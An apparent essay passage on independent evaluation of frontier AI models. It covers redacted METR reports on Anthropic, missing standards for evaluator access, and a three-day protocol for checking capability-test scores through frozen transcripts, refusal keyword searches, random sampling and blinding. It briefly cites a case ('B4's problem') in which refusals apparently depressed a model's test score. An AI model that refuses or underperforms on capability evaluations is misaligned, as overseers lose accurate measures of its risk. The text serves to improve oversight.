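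In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had occurred. Redactions to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

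The chair of a UK parliamentary committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers, so Anthropic couldn't share it with the committee either. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

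No common standard entitles outside evaluators to see how a score has changed. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information evaluators inside a company should have or how they should report their findings. Unless their agreement covers earlier scores, evaluators may see only the final one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. A claim based on a fixed threshold and a registered scoring rule would be one. Companies could also promise never to redact the number of changed verdicts, since that number would be of little use to a competitor.

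### When the release is days away

METR's review of the February report took seven weeks from the first private documents to the final drafts. By then, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. McCaslin and colleagues warn that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. Their checklist therefore includes how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

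A team with three days can keep the most important safeguards. It can save the first score and the transcripts in a file that nobody can edit, and write its rules before rereading anything. A keyword search for refusals takes minutes, and the AI Security Institute found clear evidence of B4's problem with one. On a test with several hundred attempts, reviewers can then read 75 passes and 75 failures chosen at random. By Mohl and colleagues' calculation, finding no flaws in 75 transcripts makes a flaw rate above 5% unlikely. If each transcript takes 20 minutes, four people can finish all 150 within two working days.

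A clean sample is less conclusive when the score is close to the threshold. If the model scored 40% and 5% of its failures were really successes, the true score would be 43%, still well below the 50% threshold. If it scored 48%, the same error rate would raise the true score to 50.6%. The team would then have to read more failures or treat the model as having reached the threshold.

Blinding is harder when a team is testing only one model, because the reviewers know which model wrote the answers. The team can mix in transcripts from an older model, and it can easily hide the first verdicts and the total score. It can wait until after the release to rescore older models. It can also postpone the third reviewer's rulings if it counts disputed answers as passes in the meantime.

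The team also needs a rule for when time runs out before someone has checked both passes and failures. Until that check is done, it could base the safeguards on the higher of the first and corrected scores. The company would still publish its best estimate. It could remove an unnecessary safeguard a few weeks later, but as McCaslin and colleagues point out, it often can't undo a release once it has let the public download the model's weights.
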